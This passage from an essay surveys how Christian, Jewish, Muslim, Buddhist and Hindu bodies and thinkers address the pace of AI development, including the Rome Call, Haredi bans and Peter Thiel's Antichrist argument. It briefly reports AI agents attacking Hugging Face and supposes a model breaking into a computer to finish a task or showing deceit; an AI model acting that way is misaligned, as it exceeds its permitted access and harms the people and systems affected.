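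The World Council of Churches has the widest membership of any Christian body of this kind, with some 350 Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches. In June 2023, three months after the open letter that called for a pause, its central committee issued a statement on the unregulated development of AI. The committee wanted member churches to press their governments to regulate AI promptly and create ways to hold developers accountable. Because it objected to how AI is developed as well as how people use it, it came closer to the question of pace than the Southern Baptists had that same month. But it did not say how fast development should go. A government might respond with strict licensing, which would delay new models, or with a rule on labelling AI-generated images, which would not. Member churches decide for themselves how much authority the council's statements have.

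### The Orthodox churches

The Orthodox Church is made up of self-governing churches. The Ecumenical Patriarch of Constantinople, Bartholomew, ranks first among their leaders in honour but cannot give orders to the others. He is best known outside his church for his work on the environment, and in 1997 he called harming nature a sin.

The most authoritative recent Orthodox text on technology is the encyclical of the 2016 council in Crete, over which Bartholomew presided. Four of the fourteen invited churches, including the Russian, did not attend. The bishops wrote that science lacks the means to prevent many of the problems it causes, because knowledge does not move the will, and people who know the dangers carry on as if they did not. Their view is more pessimistic than that of Benedict XVI, who trusted people to correct development when it goes wrong. If the bishops are right, publishing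 more research on the risks of AI will not by itself make anyone more careful. However, they did not mention AI, so using the encyclical to argue for slower AI development would require an inference.

Among subjects close to AI, the Russian Orthodox Church has dealt most carefully with electronic identification. In 2013 its Bishops' Council, one of its highest authorities, asked the state to let people refuse electronic identifiers and still receive public services by other means. Many believers feared being tracked, and some feared a link to the mark of the beast in the Book of Revelation. The bishops were defending a right to decline a technology, much like the right to live free of AI in the 2025 appeal from Rome. Neither the council in Crete nor the bishops in Moscow took a position on how fast anyone should develop AI.

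### Latter-day Saints

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has a central hierarchy, so its leaders can make rules for members worldwide. In March 2024 it published principles for its own use of AI, under the headings of spiritual connection, transparency, privacy and security, and accountability. These principles guide church employees' use of the technology and have no bearing on which models AI laboratories train.

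The Latter-day Saints' most prominent speaker on AI is Gerrit W. Gong, one of the twelve apostles who rank just below the church's presidency. In October 2026 he told the G20 Interfaith Forum in Salt Lake City that "the gap between AI reasoning and AI moral compass is widening". Church News' *Elder Gong proposes a new test for AI* (2026) reports his explanation that if AI systems begin to improve themselves, they may become much better at reasoning while their moral foundations are still weak, and early mistakes will get harder to correct. He cited the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July as a reminder of what was at stake.

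Gong worries about the morals of AI systems, whereas popes have worried for sixty years that human morals lag behind technology. He proposed a technical remedy called "Humanity's First Exam", a benchmark of moral reliability named in answer to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Researchers at six religious universities, including Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, have started on part of the work by measuring how models treat religion, and their first studies found systematic bias.

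Such a benchmark would help catch a chatbot that misrepresents Islam. It would be less useful against a swarm of agents, because a model may answer questions about honesty very well and still break into a computer to finish a task. Developers also tend to train towards whatever test the public watches. The exam would slow development if models had to pass it before developers could train anything stronger, but not if companies were free to publish or ignore their scores. Gong did call for stronger frameworks to "address and limit" AI that shows traits such as deceit or a will to power, but that would limit behaviour rather than pace. He also said the church does not fear AI, and he has high hopes for it.

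### AI and the Book of Revelation

Some American preachers approach AI through prophecy instead of ethics. Chapter 13 of Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, describes a beast that rules the world. A second beast makes an image of the first, gives it breath so that it can speak, and forces everyone to take a mark on the hand or forehead, without which nobody can buy or sell. Readers can easily see a chatbot in the talking image, and digital payment or facial recognition in the mark.

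This reading is most common among Christians who expect Revelation to come true as a series of future events. In the version popularised by the British preacher John Nelson Darby in the nineteenth century, Christ removes believers from the earth in the rapture. Those left behind then suffer years of tribulation under the beast, whom many identify with the Antichrist. Catholic, Orthodox, Lutheran and Reformed theologians mostly read the book as symbolic, or as partly about the Roman Empire, but some Christians outside American Protestantism share the expectation. Patriarch Kirill of Moscow said in a 2019 television interview that the Antichrist would be a person at the head of the worldwide web who controlled the whole human race.

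Prophecy can lead to resistance because a later chapter threatens eternal punishment for anyone who takes the mark. A believer who suspects that a technology is the mark or prepares the way for it has to refuse it whatever the consequences, and may want a law to protect that refusal. In 2010 Virginia's House of Delegates passed a bill against implanting microchips in people without their consent. Its sponsor, Mark Cole, mentioned that some people thought such chips might be the mark. This kind of resistance is aimed at adoption. Revelation tells the faithful to refuse the mark, but not to stop the beast from coming to power, which it treats as certain.

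For the same reason, the reading can lead to resignation. If God has already revealed that the system will arrive, lobbying against it looks futile, and preparing people's souls looks like a better use of a pastor's time. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who preached that AI wants to be God, told Mint that in roughly 50 years of ministry he had heard more anxiety about AI than about anything else, including war. He said that where it is leading did not scare him, "but it bothers me for the other people that aren't ready". He hoped AI would find cures for illnesses. But he opposed a slowdown because of competition with China, so his example does not show that prophecy makes people passive.

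Research on climate change offers better evidence. The political scientists David Barker and David Bearce found in 2013 that Americans who believed in the Second Coming were less likely to support government action on global warming, even after accounting for party. They suggested that people who expect the world to end see less point in costly measures for the distant future. AI may be different, since its dangers could arrive within a few years and resemble the prophecy more closely than rising seas do. Jesus also says that nobody knows the day or the hour, and preachers who earlier identified barcodes and credit cards as the mark of the beast were wrong, so Christians can't be sure enough that AI fulfills the prophecy to give up on governing it. The investor Peter Thiel, by contrast, invokes the Antichrist to warn against those who would restrain technology.

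### How the Amish decide on a technology

The Amish, a Christian community of about 400,000 people, mostly in rural North America, have deliberately adopted new technology slowly for more than a century. They worry about what a machine will do to a community that depends on neighbours visiting and helping one another, though they do not think machines are evil.

Each church district, of perhaps 20 to 40 families, has an unwritten set of rules called the Ordnung. When a new device appears, someone often starts using it, and the leaders may allow this while people watch how it affects the user's family and neighbours. Members discuss the rules at a council meeting before each of the year's two communions, and they are supposed to reach agreement before taking part. The bishop has great influence, but he needs the members' consent. A district may accept the device, forbid it, or allow it with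 restrictions. Districts reach different decisions and can later change them.

In the early twentieth century the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, decided against telephones in the home because they would encourage gossip and replace visits. They later allowed shared telephones in small sheds, so that a farmer could call a vet but would not chat all evening. Most Amish people may ride in a car but may not own one, because ownership would scatter the community. In both cases the Amish separated the useful part of a technology from the part they thought harmful, which they could do because they had taken time to tell them apart.

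A parish or school that took up Leo XIV's suggestion of slower adoption could copy much of the Amish approach, including the trial period and the question of how a tool affects relationships. The discipline would be harder to copy. Amish adults promise at baptism to keep the Ordnung and may be shunned if they persistently break it, whereas a teacher who uses a forbidden chatbot at home risks no comparable penalty.

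The Amish method also applies to finished products whose effects people can watch at a neighbour's farm. It did not slow the development of the telephone, and the Amish never meant it to. If a frontier system escaped control or helped someone make a biological weapon, a district that had voted against computers would be in the same danger as everyone else.

### The Christian bodies compared

Of the religious bodies whose requests are known, the Catholic Church has gone furthest towards asking for a general slowdown in AI development.

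| Body | Date | Type of statement | What it asks | Stance on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Church | May 2026 | Encyclical | Slower adoption; a politics able to slow AI; an end to the race | Closest to slowing down where safeguards lag |
| Signatories of the evangelical statement of principles | April 2019 | Joint statement published by the ERLC | Human responsibility for AI; oversight of lethal uses | None stated; guides use |
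| Southern Baptist Convention | June 2023 | Assembly resolution, not binding | "Utmost care and discernment" | None stated; guides development and use |
| National Association of Evangelicals | June 2025 | Letter to Congress | No ten-year block on state AI laws | None stated |
| National Association of Evangelicals | Autumn 2026 | Policy statement | Press coverage gives no details | Not established |
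| Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) | August 2026 | Summit | A summit does not set policy | None follows from it |
| Evangelical Lutheran Church in America | Autumn 2026 | Theological paper | Wider discussion of AI | None follows from its stated aim |
| National Council of Churches (US) | October 2026 | Round table | Guidance to be discussed in 2027 | None yet |
| Church of England | April 2024 | Archbishop's signature on the *Rome Call* | Six ethical principles | None stated; guides use |
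| World Council of Churches | June 2023 | Central committee statement | Prompt regulation and accountability | No speed set; wants development regulated |
| Ecumenical Patriarchate, with nine other Orthodox churches | June 2016 | Council encyclical | Moral responsibility in science; no mention of AI | None on AI |
| Russian Orthodox Church | February 2013 | Bishops' Council document | Freedom to refuse electronic identification | None on AI |
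| Latter-day Saints | March 2024 | Principles for the church's own use | Transparency, privacy, accountability | None stated; guides use |
| Latter-day Saints | October 2026 | Apostle's speech | A moral benchmark for AI models | No limit on speed; wants morality to catch up |
| Amish districts | Continuing | Community rules, binding on members | A decision by the community before members adopt a device | Slow adoption; no position on development |

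## Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu positions, and joint interfaith statements

Leaders from more than ten religions have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which came from a Vatican academy. They could all accept it partly because its drafters did not ask anyone to slow AI development. Judaism, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism also have much older arguments about danger, power and desire that bear on the pace of development, but the people applying them to AI are often individual scholars and teachers, whose views do not bind anyone else.

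### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

Five people signed the Call first, on 28 February 2020, according to Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). They were Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia for the Pontifical Academy for Life, Brad Smith of Microsoft, John Kelly of IBM, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and Italy's innovation minister. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) sets out six principles:

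- Transparency: AI systems must "in principle" be explainable.
- Inclusion: developers must consider everyone's needs, so that everyone can benefit.
- Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
- Impartiality: they must not create or act on bias.
- Reliability: the systems must work reliably.
- Security and privacy: the systems must be secure and respect their users' privacy.

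The drafters also wanted new regulation for riskier technologies such as facial recognition. They assumed that progress would be rapid, writing that it was time to prepare for a future where machines would have a more important role.

A company can sign such a text without changing its development schedule. Smith said that Microsoft's signature affirmed its commitment to "develop and deploy" AI with a clear focus on ethics, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020). IBM pointed out that its own principles already included the text's six principles. Signing also had commercial value, as clients increasingly wanted reassurance about bias, discrimination and privacy, according to Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, quoted in Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*. A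 limit on the pace of development would have offered those clients nothing, and it would have put Microsoft and IBM at a disadvantage against Facebook, Google and Amazon, which had not signed, as Fortune (2020) noted.

Strictly enforcing the Call's first principle, that AI systems be explainable, would slow AI a great deal. If Leo XIV is right that nobody fully understands today's systems, no frontier model is explainable in the ordinary sense, and developers would have to wait for better science. But the words "in principle" allow exceptions, and the Call provides for no inspectors or penalties. Fortune expected critics to find it vague and impractical for this reason.

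Paglia's defence was that shared principles had to come first. He called the signing "a first step which is a prelude to others" and described the text as a first attempt at a common ethical language. That was reasonable in 2020, because people cannot agree that safeguards lag behind AI until they agree on what the safeguards should protect, and a demand to slow down would probably have kept the companies away. The defence is weaker now because the later steps mostly added signatories, including the chipmaker Qualcomm in June 2025, and did not create the institutions that Leo was still asking for in October 2026.

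### The Jewish and Muslim signatures, and Hiroshima

On 10 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Jewish and a Muslim leader signed the Call at the Vatican. Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023) identifies them as Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weisz, a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and Sheikh Al-Mahfoudh bin Abdallah of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which promotes peace from within Islamic scholarship. The sheikh was the Forum's secretary general, according to FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023).

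The largest signing took place in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) counted eleven religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants from 13 countries. It added that, since 85 per cent of people identify with a religion and leaders of all the major ones had signed, the Call was "representative of most people on the planet". This is an overstatement, because no Hindu or Buddhist elected the people who signed, and most believers have probably never heard of the document.

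The meeting produced two further texts, both from Religions for Peace Japan. The *Hiroshima Addendum* applies the six principles to generative AI, asking for instance that users be able to recognise machine-made images and text immediately. It treats governance as a continuing process that should let humanity "fully exploit" the technology's potential. In the more urgent *Hiroshima Appeal* (2024), the participants feared that armies might leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI, and wanted governments and the UN to deal with this and with autonomous weapons as quickly as possible. They did not ask for slower development of AI in general.

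The participants based the appeal on the Golden Rule, that people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. The rule could support a stronger demand, that developers who would object to a rival gambling with everyone's lives should not do so themselves. The participants didn't take the argument this far, which may be because of how they reached agreement. Father Paolo Ciucci, who helped to organise the event, told Religion News Service that religions would never finish if they sat down to discuss theology, but could all work together for the betterment of humanity. This approach allows many people to take part, but it tends to exclude anything that would make some of them withdraw.

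Other joint statements have also concentrated on weapons and control. Christian and Jewish leaders signed one in Rome asking that AI stay under human control, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. In April 2026, a group took the narrower question of weapons to Congress, according to the headline of Axios' *Faith leaders urge Congress to limit AI weapons* (2026). The Rome Declaration of July 2026 went further than any of these with its request for the means to slow frontier development, but most of its participants were not speaking for religions.

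### Jewish law and uncertain danger

In Jewish law, the duty to save a life, *pikuach nefesh*, overrides almost every other commandment. The Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, compiled about 1,800 years ago, applies this duty even when the danger is uncertain. If a building collapses on the Sabbath, people must dig even if they don't know whether anyone is underneath or still alive. A rabbi who applied this rule to AI would reach something like Francis's precautionary principle, since the rule requires action before the danger is proven.

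In the eighteenth century, however, Ezekiel Landau, the chief rabbi of Prague, limited the rule. Rabbis in London had asked him whether doctors could dissect a dead patient to learn how to treat others. Landau answered that saving life overrides a prohibition only when a patient who might benefit is at hand, because otherwise almost any prohibition would give way to some imaginable future good. His limit weakens the argument for delaying AI if the catastrophe is remote and speculative, and equally weakens the argument for haste, which often relies on patients whom a future AI might cure. So the outcome depends on whether AI already endangers people, and someone alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face would say that it does.

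Deuteronomy requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof so that nobody falls off. The duty belongs to the builder and applies before any accident. The rule allows people to build as many houses as they want, provided each has a parapet, which makes it a fair analogy for slowing AI development where safeguards lag. Rabbi Joseph Potasnik of the New York Board of Rabbis used similar language in April 2026, when he told an audience that included AI companies that knowledge "without guardrails" can be very dangerous. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) reports that he also quoted Moses' plea in Deuteronomy to "choose life".

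Few rabbis have developed such arguments. In *Rabbinic Discourse on Artificial Intelligence is Upside-Down*, rishonimpodcast complained that rabbinic literature had given virtually no serious treatment to the possibility of catastrophe, but moderate attention to whether AIs have souls. Rabbi Max Hollander made a similar complaint after the Hugging Face attack, in eJewishPhilanthropy's *Jews are having the wrong conversation about artificial intelligence*. He quoted a rabbinic commentary on Ecclesiastes in which God warns Adam not to ruin the world, because there will be nobody after him to repair it. Hollander wanted Jews to press officials for AI regulation and make it central to how they vote. He works for the Jewish Federations of North America but wrote in his own name.

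### The golem

Hollander's other argument comes from the golem, a clay creature that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend. He thinks its most important feature was that its maker could stop it. In a well-known version, the rabbi writes the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead, then stops it by erasing one letter, which leaves the word for "dead".

An older version, about Rabbi Elijah of Chelm in Poland, is more about timing. His golem kept growing, and he began to fear it would destroy the world. In one account, it scratched his face when he removed the holy name that gave it life. In another, which Jacob Grimm retold in 1808, it had grown so tall that the rabbi could no longer reach its forehead. He ordered it to pull off his boots, erased the letter when it bent down, and died under the falling clay. He always had a way to stop the golem, but waiting made it much more dangerous to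 use. Campaigners for slower AI make the same argument about systems that improve themselves.

The legends do not condemn making a golem, though. In the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and stories, a scholar called Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague. The colleague finds that the man cannot speak and returns him to dust, but does not rebuke Rava. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, took a similarly relaxed view when he helped dedicate a new computer at Israel's Weizmann Institute in 1965. He named it the golem of Rehovot and asked it and its makers to develop peacefully and not destroy the world.

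The golem comparison is also used for questions other than pace. Rabbi Yuval Cherlow, who heads the ethics department of the Israeli organisation Tzohar, calls AI a golem because it cannot bear responsibility, and concludes that it must not issue religious rulings, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Раввин Юваль Шерло* ("Rabbi Yuval Cherlow"). Some rabbis who know the technology are not especially afraid of it. Mois Navon, formerly a senior figure at the driving-technology company Mobileye, sees dangers in AI but does not accept the horror scenarios about AI agents, according to ynet's *אנשים יוצרים קשר רגשי עם הבינה המלאכותית, אבל ה–AI לא חי* (2026) ("People form an emotional bond with AI, but the AI is not alive").

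### What Jewish institutions have decided

In 2019, the Conservative movement's law committee approved a legal opinion on AI and autonomous machines, mainly about who is responsible for harm a machine causes and whether a machine can perform religious duties. The Reform movement's rabbis devoted an issue of their journal to AI, CCAR's *The Reform Jewish Quarterly Fall 2025* (2025), but its articles do not bind the movement. No Jewish denomination appears to have taken a position on how fast companies should build AI. Evolve's *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by an AI researcher on the Reconstructionist movement's site, comes fairly close to the subject. The researcher wants mandatory evaluation of new systems immediately, but strongly doubts that AI threatens human existence. Such a rule could delay releases for reasons unrelated to extinction.

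Some Jewish thinkers feel they lack an institution to address AI. Sara Wolkenfeld of Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, said in autumn 2026 that she was jealous of what other faiths had invested in AI, including Leo's encyclical, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *Jewish tech thinkers warn funders can't afford to keep out of conversations* (2026). In *Judaism at the Speed of Technological Change* (2023), the scholar David Zvi Kalman described a public frustration that also applies to most religious bodies: "We want the pace of change to slow down, but it doesn't."

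The firmest Jewish rulings on AI come from Haredi rabbis, who lead strictly Orthodox communities that limit contact with secular culture. Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia* recounts that 25 of them signed a ban on AI chatbots in June 2023. The ban covered business as well as religious study, and the rabbis wrote that there was "no way of making this permissible", according to Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it's forbidden to use AI*. The Skver Hasidic movement had issued its own ban about a month earlier.

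In February 2026, the rabbis of Gur, a large Hasidic dynasty, forbade any "dialogue" with AI, even for work or with a company's automated customer service, but allowed approved tools that only produce an output, such as a picture. According to Israel National News, they called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and worried about people who had become addicted to the company of a "non-living entity". The distinction makes sense given that worry, since an image generator doesn't offer companionship. Karlin-Stolin, a smaller Hasidic community, bars teenagers from using AI on their own and lets adults use it only to get specific, necessary information.

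In January 2026 more than a dozen rabbis met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a communal fast against AI. *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* (Keene) describes their reasons. One was that people used to an agreeable chatbot would lose the ability to cope with friction at home. Another was *ameilut*, the toil of studying Torah, which they regard as holy in itself. A man who gets his Sabbath commentary from a machine has the text without the effort that they consider the point of study. Better engineering cannot answer this objection, since a safer and more capable model would increase the temptation to skip that effort.

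The bans have had limited success. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that other Haredim mocked the Lakewood meeting and argued that AI has kosher uses. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) found that the technology has entered Haredi society in Israel anyway, and that the rabbis' campaign against it began weakly and far too late. AI may follow the precedent of the internet, which some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to oppose in 2012. Their leaders first wanted a total ban but settled for filters, and online business now supports many of their families. Like the rules of the Amish, the rabbis' rulings on AI concern its adoption, not its development.

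### Islam: trust, public interest and preventing harm

The Quran describes human beings as God's stewards (*khalifa*) on earth. In another verse, God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it in fear, and humanity accepts it. Muslims who write about technology often start from these passages, because a steward may use what he looks after but must answer to its owner. Like Benedict's view of tilling and keeping the earth, stewardship supports invention within limits but does not set its pace.

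Islamic law is more specific. Jurists have long argued from *maslaha*, the public interest, which includes protecting life, intellect and property. They also cite a saying of Muhammad that there should be no harm and no returning of harm. The Ottoman civil code of the 1870s turned such reasoning into maxims, including that preventing harm comes before gaining benefits and that people may have to bear a private harm to avert a public one. Together these two maxims would let a government hold back a profitable AI project that endangered everyone, even if it promised large benefits.

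The same code has a maxim that doubt does not remove certainty, and many jurists hold that things are permitted until there is evidence against them. A Muslim who opposes a slowdown can cite both principles. The eleventh-century scholar al-Ghazali set especially strict conditions for overriding an ordinary rule in the public interest. He discussed an enemy army that advances using captured Muslims as shields, and thought defenders could shoot at the captives only if the need was vital, certain and shared by the whole community. The need to prevent an AI catastrophe would be vital and shared, but nobody can call it certain. Yet al-Ghazali was deciding whether innocent people could be killed. Delaying a training run is a far smaller wrong, if it is one at all, so it should need weaker evidence.

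Muslim institutions have acted on AI, though their best-known actions are general. The Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace signed the Rome Call and helped to organise the Hiroshima meeting. There, its president, Abdallah bin Bayyah, who also chairs the UAE's fatwa council, said he hoped the benefits of technology would build a "more tolerant, peaceful and virtuous world". The UAE has had a minister for AI since 2017 and invests heavily in the technology, so it would be awkward for an institution based there to recommend delay.

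Ahmed al-Tayeb, the Grand Imam of al-Azhar, said in October 2025 that al-Azhar was working with the Vatican and the Muslim Council of Elders on a charter for the ethics of AI, which he had begun with Pope Francis. A joint charter would carry more weight than either man's speeches, but the plan to write one does not commit al-Azhar to any particular pace of AI development. In 2019, some 1,200 scholars endorsed the Charter of Makkah, an initiative of the Mecca-based Muslim World League. They described wasting and polluting natural resources as a violation of the rights of future generations. A scholar could extend that principle to a technology that endangers future generations, but the argument would not be the League's.

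### Buddhism: craving, intention and heedfulness

The Buddha taught that suffering arises from craving, and Buddhist writers on AI mostly ask what desires lead people to build and use it. In *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), the philosopher Peter Hershock argues that systems designed to capture attention feed people's cravings and leave them less free to change. The argument also applies to developers. A company that fears being overtaken and wants to dominate a market acts from motives that Buddhists try to weaken, so a Buddhist has grounds to distrust the race to build AI, whatever it produces. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom holds that a machine cannot be truly excellent technically unless it is also ethically good. On this view, making models more capable but less trustworthy would be poor progress.

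Buddhist ethics also gives great weight to intention, but the texts condemn carelessness too. The Buddha identified karma with intention, so a developer who means well seems to be in a better position than one who builds weapons, a trade that the early texts forbid to lay followers. Intention alone would be a weak basis for caution about AI, because the accidents that safety researchers fear would happen without anyone intending them. The duty to be careful is more relevant to such accidents. According to tradition, the Buddha's last words told his followers to strive with heedfulness, and a developer who trains a system he cannot control, while knowing the danger, fails to do so.

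Compassion makes the conclusion less certain, because Buddhists, like Leo's followers, would have to count the suffering that a delay prolongs.

Hershock and Hongladarom are scholars and speak only for themselves. The Dalai Lama brought scientists and philosophers to Dharamsala in October 2025 for a conference on minds, AI and ethics, but it did not issue a ruling. The Buddhist leaders who signed the Rome Call at Hiroshima made a formal commitment, but only to its six principles. Their host was Yoshiharu Tomatsu, a priest of Japan's Pure Land school who chairs Religions for Peace Japan. In Religions for Peace Japan's *平和のための AI 倫理* (2024) ("AI ethics for peace"), he described his organisation's mission as promoting equality and mutual respect.

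### Hinduism and the proposal for an interfaith alliance

Hindu leaders also signed at Hiroshima. The most detailed Hindu argument came two years later in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, an ABP Live opinion article published after the Rome Declaration of July 2026. It draws on Shriram Sharma Acharya, who founded the All World Gayatri Pariwar, a large religious movement based in Haridwar. He taught that science gives power and spirituality gives direction, and that scientific advance without moral refinement causes suffering. The article also cites the Gayatri Mantra, a prayer in which Hindus ask for their intellect to be guided, and contrasts building more intelligent machines with cultivating wiser minds.

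Paul VI and John Paul II said much the same about power and moral growth, and proposed the same remedy. The writer wants consciousness to mature and says this does not require rejecting innovation. A well-known Hindu story gives a harsher picture of power without wisdom. The god Shiva grants the demon Bhasmasura the power to turn anyone to ashes by touching their head, and the demon immediately tries it on Shiva. Vishnu has to trick the demon into touching his own head. Shiva's mistake was to grant the power before considering what the demon would do with it, so the story is closer to an argument about developing AI than about using it.

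The article mainly proposes an "enduring interfaith alliance", with an international council on AI ethics and human survival. India would begin by convening a dialogue among religions on preventing catastrophe. Governments would separately cooperate, "without obstructing innovation", on matters such as biosecurity and military escalation, along lines suggested by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. The article's reverence for Acharya suggests that a follower wrote it, but nothing in it shows that the Gayatri Pariwar adopted the proposal. The article also wrongly presents the Rome Declaration as a companion to Leo's encyclical.

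A permanent council could respond within weeks to an incident such as the Hugging Face attack, whereas signatories of the Rome Call accept a fixed text. If the council's mandate were limited to survival, its members would also have to discuss dangers that the Call leaves out. But they would still need to agree, and a council that included both the Abu Dhabi Forum and Haredi rabbis would find it easy to condemn autonomous weapons but much harder to decide whether a company in California should postpone its next model.

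## The religious case against slowing down

Religious opposition to slowing AI comes mostly from individual believers rather than churches, and American Christians have made the most detailed arguments for it. Some believe God wants people to invent. Others think a power able to stop invention everywhere would be worse than the dangers it prevented, or that a country that restrains itself leaves the technology to a worse country. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and each claim rules out different policies.

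### Invention as a share in God's work

In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image after making everything else, and many theologians infer that creating things is part of the likeness. John Paul II wrote in *Laborem Exercens*, his 1981 encyclical on work, that people share in the Creator's activity through their work. The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner called the human being a "created co-creator". Michael Novak, a Catholic philosopher who defended capitalism on religious grounds, wrote in 1982 that creation left to itself is incomplete and that God calls people to bring out what he has hidden in it. On this view, a society that makes invention difficult wastes a gift from God.

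The investor Peter Thiel, a Protestant who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, made a related argument in his 2015 essay "Against Edenism". It appeared beside an essay by Novak in Volume 254 of *First Things*, an American journal of religion and public life. The Bible begins in a garden and ends in a city, so Thiel thinks Christians should look forward to something new and not back to unspoiled nature. But the verse he quotes describes the city as "coming down out of heaven from God", which suggests that people do not build it.

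An older argument appeals to charity. Francis Bacon, the English statesman who set out much of the programme of modern science around 1620, hoped that the arts and sciences would restore some of the mastery over nature that humanity lost at the Fall. He warned that the lust for power had ruined the angels and the lust for knowledge had ruined man, but wrote that "of charity there can be no excess". By this standard, someone who could develop a cure but chooses not to is like the priest and the Levite in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who had not injured the man at the roadside but walked past him. Scholars disagree about whether Bacon was sincere. Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe suspect that he was secretly an atheist, while a contributor to The New Atlantis finds genuine religious conviction behind his plans for science.

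In paragraph 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he appeals to developers, Leo XIV accepts the premise that invention can share in God's creative work. A Catholic therefore can't answer the argument by saying that people should leave creation alone. But the premise doesn't settle how fast anyone should work. The God of Genesis works in stages, looks at what he has made and rests on the seventh day. Leo's model of good building is Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem. Colsy (2026) explains in *Is Magnifica Humanitas aimed at Peter Thiel’s techno-political empire?* that Leo contrasts Nehemiah with the builders of Babel. According to the Bible, Nehemiah's workers finished in 52 days, so Leo can hardly object to speed itself.

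Charity is a better reason for haste, because people are ill now. Thomas Aquinas taught that prohibitions on doing wrong bind at every moment, but duties to help others do not. A researcher who could save a few patients sooner by endangering a whole town should therefore wait. But every drug trial carries some risk, so this argument for waiting works only if the danger from AI is grave. Believers who agree about charity may still disagree about whether it is.

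In a November 2025 post on X, Leo had already said that innovation could be a form of "participation in the divine act of creation" and urged the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. Lepore's *Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical Warns of AI's Threat to Human Values* places the meme among Silicon Valley's hostile reactions to the pope. The meme contained no argument, but in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) Andreessen had written that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". His secular argument reaches much the same conclusion as the Christian appeal to charity, but a Christian must also ask whether the work endangers anyone, which requires the moral discernment that Andreessen mocked.

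### Thiel's argument about the Antichrist

In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a final ruler who unites the world under himself shortly before its end. Thiel gave four private lectures about him in San Francisco in September 2025, and The Washington Post reported on leaked recordings the following month. He lectured on the subject again in Rome in March 2026, at the Palazzo Orsini Taverna, as a guest of the Vincenzo Gioberti Cultural Association, according to Limbu (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings Antichrist lectures to Rome*. He and Wolfe have also published two essays on the theme, beginning with First Things' *Voyages to the End of the World* in autumn 2025. Taken together with his interviews, these give an argument in six steps:

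1. Technology can now destroy the world. Thiel regards nuclear war, environmental catastrophe and runaway AI as real threats, according to Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*.
2. Frightened people want someone to protect them from science.
3. Only a worldwide authority could do so, because research that one country forbids can move to another. Thiel and Wolfe cite *One World or None?*, a 1946 film calling for world control of atomic energy, and Robert Oppenheimer's agreement that lasting peace required world government.
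4. An authority strong enough to stop research everywhere would be a tyranny with no free country left outside it.
5. People would accept it willingly, because its ruler would promise "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul. Thiel told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in June 2025 that the Antichrist would take over by talking about Armageddon "nonstop".
6. Those who demand that science stop are therefore preparing his rule, whatever they intend.

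In the leaked lectures, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and he named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the type. He calls such people "legionnaires" of the Antichrist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that they serve the Antichrist without knowing it.

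Thiel and Wolfe write that a Christian asked to choose between Armageddon and the Antichrist answers "Neither" and prays for new miracles and new technologies. They illustrate this with two comics. In *Watchmen*, a billionaire stages an alien attack that kills millions, and the terrified superpowers form a world government. In the Japanese manga *One Piece*, a world government has ruled for eight hundred years and suppresses the technology of an earlier age. Thiel and Wolfe prefer *One Piece* because it shows what life would be like long after people had given up freedom for safety.

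The third step has support from people who do not share Thiel's religion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that if a future invention made mass destruction easy, civilisation could reliably protect itself only with much stronger global governance and preventive policing. Yudkowsky wants an international halt to advanced AI, enforced by states with military action if necessary. One can reasonably ask who would control such a system and how anyone could dismantle it.

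The fourth step is weaker, because countries have restrained technologies together without forming a world state. They have banned blinding lasers and, since 1975, biological weapons. Compliance has been imperfect, as when the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, but the treaties did not lead to world government. Thiel would need to show that AI is different. He might say that it needs more intrusive inspection, but that is a reason to design the inspections carefully.

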